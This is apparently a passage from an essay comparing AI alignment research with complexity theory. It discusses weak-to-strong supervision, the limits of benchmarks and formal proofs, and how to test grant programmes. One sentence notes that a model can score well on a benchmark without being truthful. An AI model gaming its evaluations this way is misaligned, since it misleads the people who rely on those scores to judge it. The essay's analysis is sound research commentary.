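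Automated research has come close to that area. According to a summary of earlier work in Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, agents outperformed human researchers at training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. Researchers studying this problem can withhold the correct answers during training and use them for scoring afterwards, but nobody will have those answers when the systems know more than people.

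### Where the comparison with complexity theory fails

In his talk *Reform AI Alignment*, Aaronson (2023) argued that a science needs either data or a clear mathematical theory, so that something outside the researcher can show when he is wrong. He said that alignment had neither until shortly before the talk. The ten failures and their tests show that it now has data, but in the abstract of his talk *AI Safety and Theoretical Computer Science*, Aaronson (2024) still called progress "almost entirely empirical".

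Complexity theorists in the 1970s had mathematicians to check their proofs and engineers to give them problems. Alignment theorists also have mathematicians to check their proofs, at least for debate and similar topics. They have plenty of practical problems too, but these are not stated mathematically. A manager who wanted the shortest route had already stated a mathematical problem, whereas a company that wants a truthful model has not. Benchmarks are a precise substitute, but a model can score well on one without being truthful.

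Theory was also easier to connect to practice in computing than it is in alignment. A Turing machine is very unlike a real computer, but each can simulate the other with only a polynomial slowdown, so theorems about which problems take polynomial time on a Turing machine also hold for real computers. A university alignment course in 2024 spent about half its time on idealized AI systems, such as perfect planners. According to *About This Course* (2024), such models allow precise statements, but future systems will differ from them in crucial ways. No known theorem limits how far a trained network can depart from what is proved about a perfect planner.

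Formal checking does not remove this difficulty. A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean version of OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, did not match the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code is still a correct solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. If experts can overlook such a mismatch in a famous problem, they could more easily overlook one between a theorem about an AI system and what its users want.

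Failure also had milder consequences in complexity theory. A scheduler who learned that his problem was NP-complete could use an approximate method and lose a little money. A method for aligning AI that works on nearly all inputs may still fail on the ones that matter.

### What to watch for

The Alignment Project's awards make it possible to test the effect of support. Besides the 60 winners, about 40 applicants reached the last stage but were not funded. Comparing what the two groups publish by 2029 would follow the method of the studies of health research grants. If a third of each group are theorists, the comparison is between 20 winners and about 14 unsuccessful applicants. If theorists typically write three papers in that time, with a standard deviation of two, the standard error of the difference would be 2 × √(1/20 + 1/14), or about 0.7 papers. Only a gain of about 1.4 papers or more,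 nearly half the typical output, would then be clearly distinguishable from chance.

If a shortage of posts and referees is the obstacle, funded theorists should start to use one another's theorems, and the separate topics on Roth's syllabus should begin to share techniques. A rise in the number of papers would not be enough, since money raises output in any subject. If output rises but each group cites only itself, the lack of a central result is the better explanation. The strongest evidence for that explanation would be a single definition or reduction that drew dozens of papers from researchers unconnected to its author within two or three years, without a new grant program, as Karp's list did.

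Someone could test AI-produced theory by giving the UK AI Security Institute's published problems about debate to the model that wrote the October manuscripts and counting how many it settles. If it settles most of them and human specialists find the answers useful for training real systems, the shortage of alignment theorists matters much less than it seems. If it proves the theorems but nobody can say what they imply for real systems, the missing step is connecting the mathematics to those systems. An AI system proposing a definition that human researchers adopted and built on would be stronger evidence than proofs alone.
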